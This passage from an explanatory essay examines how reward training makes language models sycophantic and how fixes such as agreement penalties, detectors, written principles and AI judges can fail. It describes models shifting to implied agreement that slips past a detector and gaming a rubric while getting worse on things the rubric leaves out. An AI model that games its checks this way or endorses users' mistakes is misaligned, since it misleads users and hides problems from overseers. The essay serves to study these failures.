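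The right penalty usually depends on the pressure, β. In another earlier example, every correction scored 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers scored 0 and the remaining one scored 5. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.47 and m₀ is 2.72, so λ is 0. At β = 2, m₁ is 221 and m₀ is 7.4, so λ is 1.7. A developer who calculated the penalty at β = 1 and then trained at β = 2 would apply no penalty, and agreement would rise to 88%.

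The method cancels the shift whether the bias came from the judges or the reward model. But it only returns agreement to the base model's level, so if the base model agreed with 20% of mistakes, the trained model still will.

Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement unchanged. Suppose agreement starts at 20% on two prompts and earns 1.5 extra units of reward on the first and 0.5 on the second. At β = 2, a shared penalty of about 1.15 keeps the average at 20%, but agreement rises to 33% on the first prompt and falls to 6% on the second.

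#### The detector the penalty needs

To apply the penalty, a developer needs a detector that recognises when a user has made a false claim and when an answer agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues suggest an AI judge or a small trained classifier. Recognising a false claim takes knowledge of the subject, which the original judges lacked. Recognising agreement can also be difficult, because an answer can endorse a claim by what it emphasises or leaves out.

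Training can exploit whatever the detector misses. Suppose 80% of the base model's answers correct the mistake, 18% openly agree with it and 2% only imply agreement. Both kinds of agreement earn one extra unit of reward, and the developer subtracts one unit whenever the detector finds agreement, but it recognises only open agreement. At β = 5, open agreement falls to about 5% of answers while implied agreement rises to 75%. A developer who relied on the detector's reports would see only the fall in open agreement and wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked.

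Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier study that reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score during best-of-N selection. They haven't tested their own minimal version in training.

### Written principles and AI judges

A developer can also write rules for what makes a good answer and have an AI, rather than people, judge individual answers by those rules. *RLHS* describes the best-known version, constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and revises answers and gives feedback used to train a reward model.

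This removes some causes of judge error. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and a rule can require it to put accuracy before warmth. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, because explicit rules can avoid biases that people show in comparisons.

But an AI judge's own training still affects its judgments. In the experiments on rewritten answers, AI judges chose the more agreeable version much more often than people did. Changing the judge can also change the results substantially. When Amatya and colleagues had a second model regrade answers to questions about common misconceptions, up to a third of the labels changed.

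AI judges that write out principles may also learn directly from human picks. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs a positive reward when its verdict matched the human label and −1 when it didn't. Qiyuan Chen and colleagues also rewarded their RIGHTDIFF judge for finding relevant differences between answers, but only if its final verdict matched the human label. Suppose the person had picked the answer that wrongly named Venus as the planet nearest to the Earth on average. A judge that correctly explained why the answer is Mercury would score −1 under the first scheme and 0 under the second. Written reasoning makes the verdict easier to inspect, but training on this label would still teach the judge to repeat the human error.

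Principles can also fail because they are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that trained models could satisfy a rubric's criteria while getting worse at things the rubric didn't mention, such as factual precision, relevance and brevity. A stronger AI judge made fewer mistakes in applying the rubric but didn't prevent this. AI judges using the rubric scored the trained model higher than the original, but judges of the same kind preferred the original when they weren't given the rubric.

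Adding "be accurate" to the list helps only when the AI judge can distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Asking the Claude 2 reward model for strict truth had the same limit.

### When nobody can yet check

Suppose a woman asks whether a newly approved drug is safe to take with a herbal remedy, and nobody has studied the combination. A check against sources would reasonably penalise both "it's safe" and "it's dangerous", because neither has support. But it would also give full marks to a reply that described the drug accurately and ignored her question. The best reply would tell her that nobody has studied the combination. A judge with a search engine can check that claim because it is about the evidence, even though whether the combination is safe remains unknown.

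A debate could help in the same way. Neither model can establish whether the combination is safe, but each could point out that the other has no study to cite. A judge might still favor whichever model gave the more plausible account of how the two substances interact.

A written rule could require the reply to admit when evidence is missing. An AI judge can easily check whether a reply contains such an admission, but checking whether it is justified requires knowledge of the research. Without that knowledge, the rule will also reward needless doubt about well-studied drugs. The penalty on agreement can't help here, because no detector can determine whether the combination is safe, as the woman hopes.

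Only later judgment could settle the question itself, and individual experience would not be enough. If the combination seriously harmed one person in 100, the other 99 would look back on "it's safe" as good advice. A reward based on each user's hindsight would favour that reply, even though a study comparing thousands of patients could show it was wrong.

Until such a study exists, developers have to hope that what a model learns from checkable questions carries over to open ones. Wei and colleagues' results are encouraging, because credit for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers on question sets outside the training data. But someone already knew the answers to all of those questions. A stricter test would record a model's replies to open questions, including how confident it was in each, and score them once studies have answered the questions.
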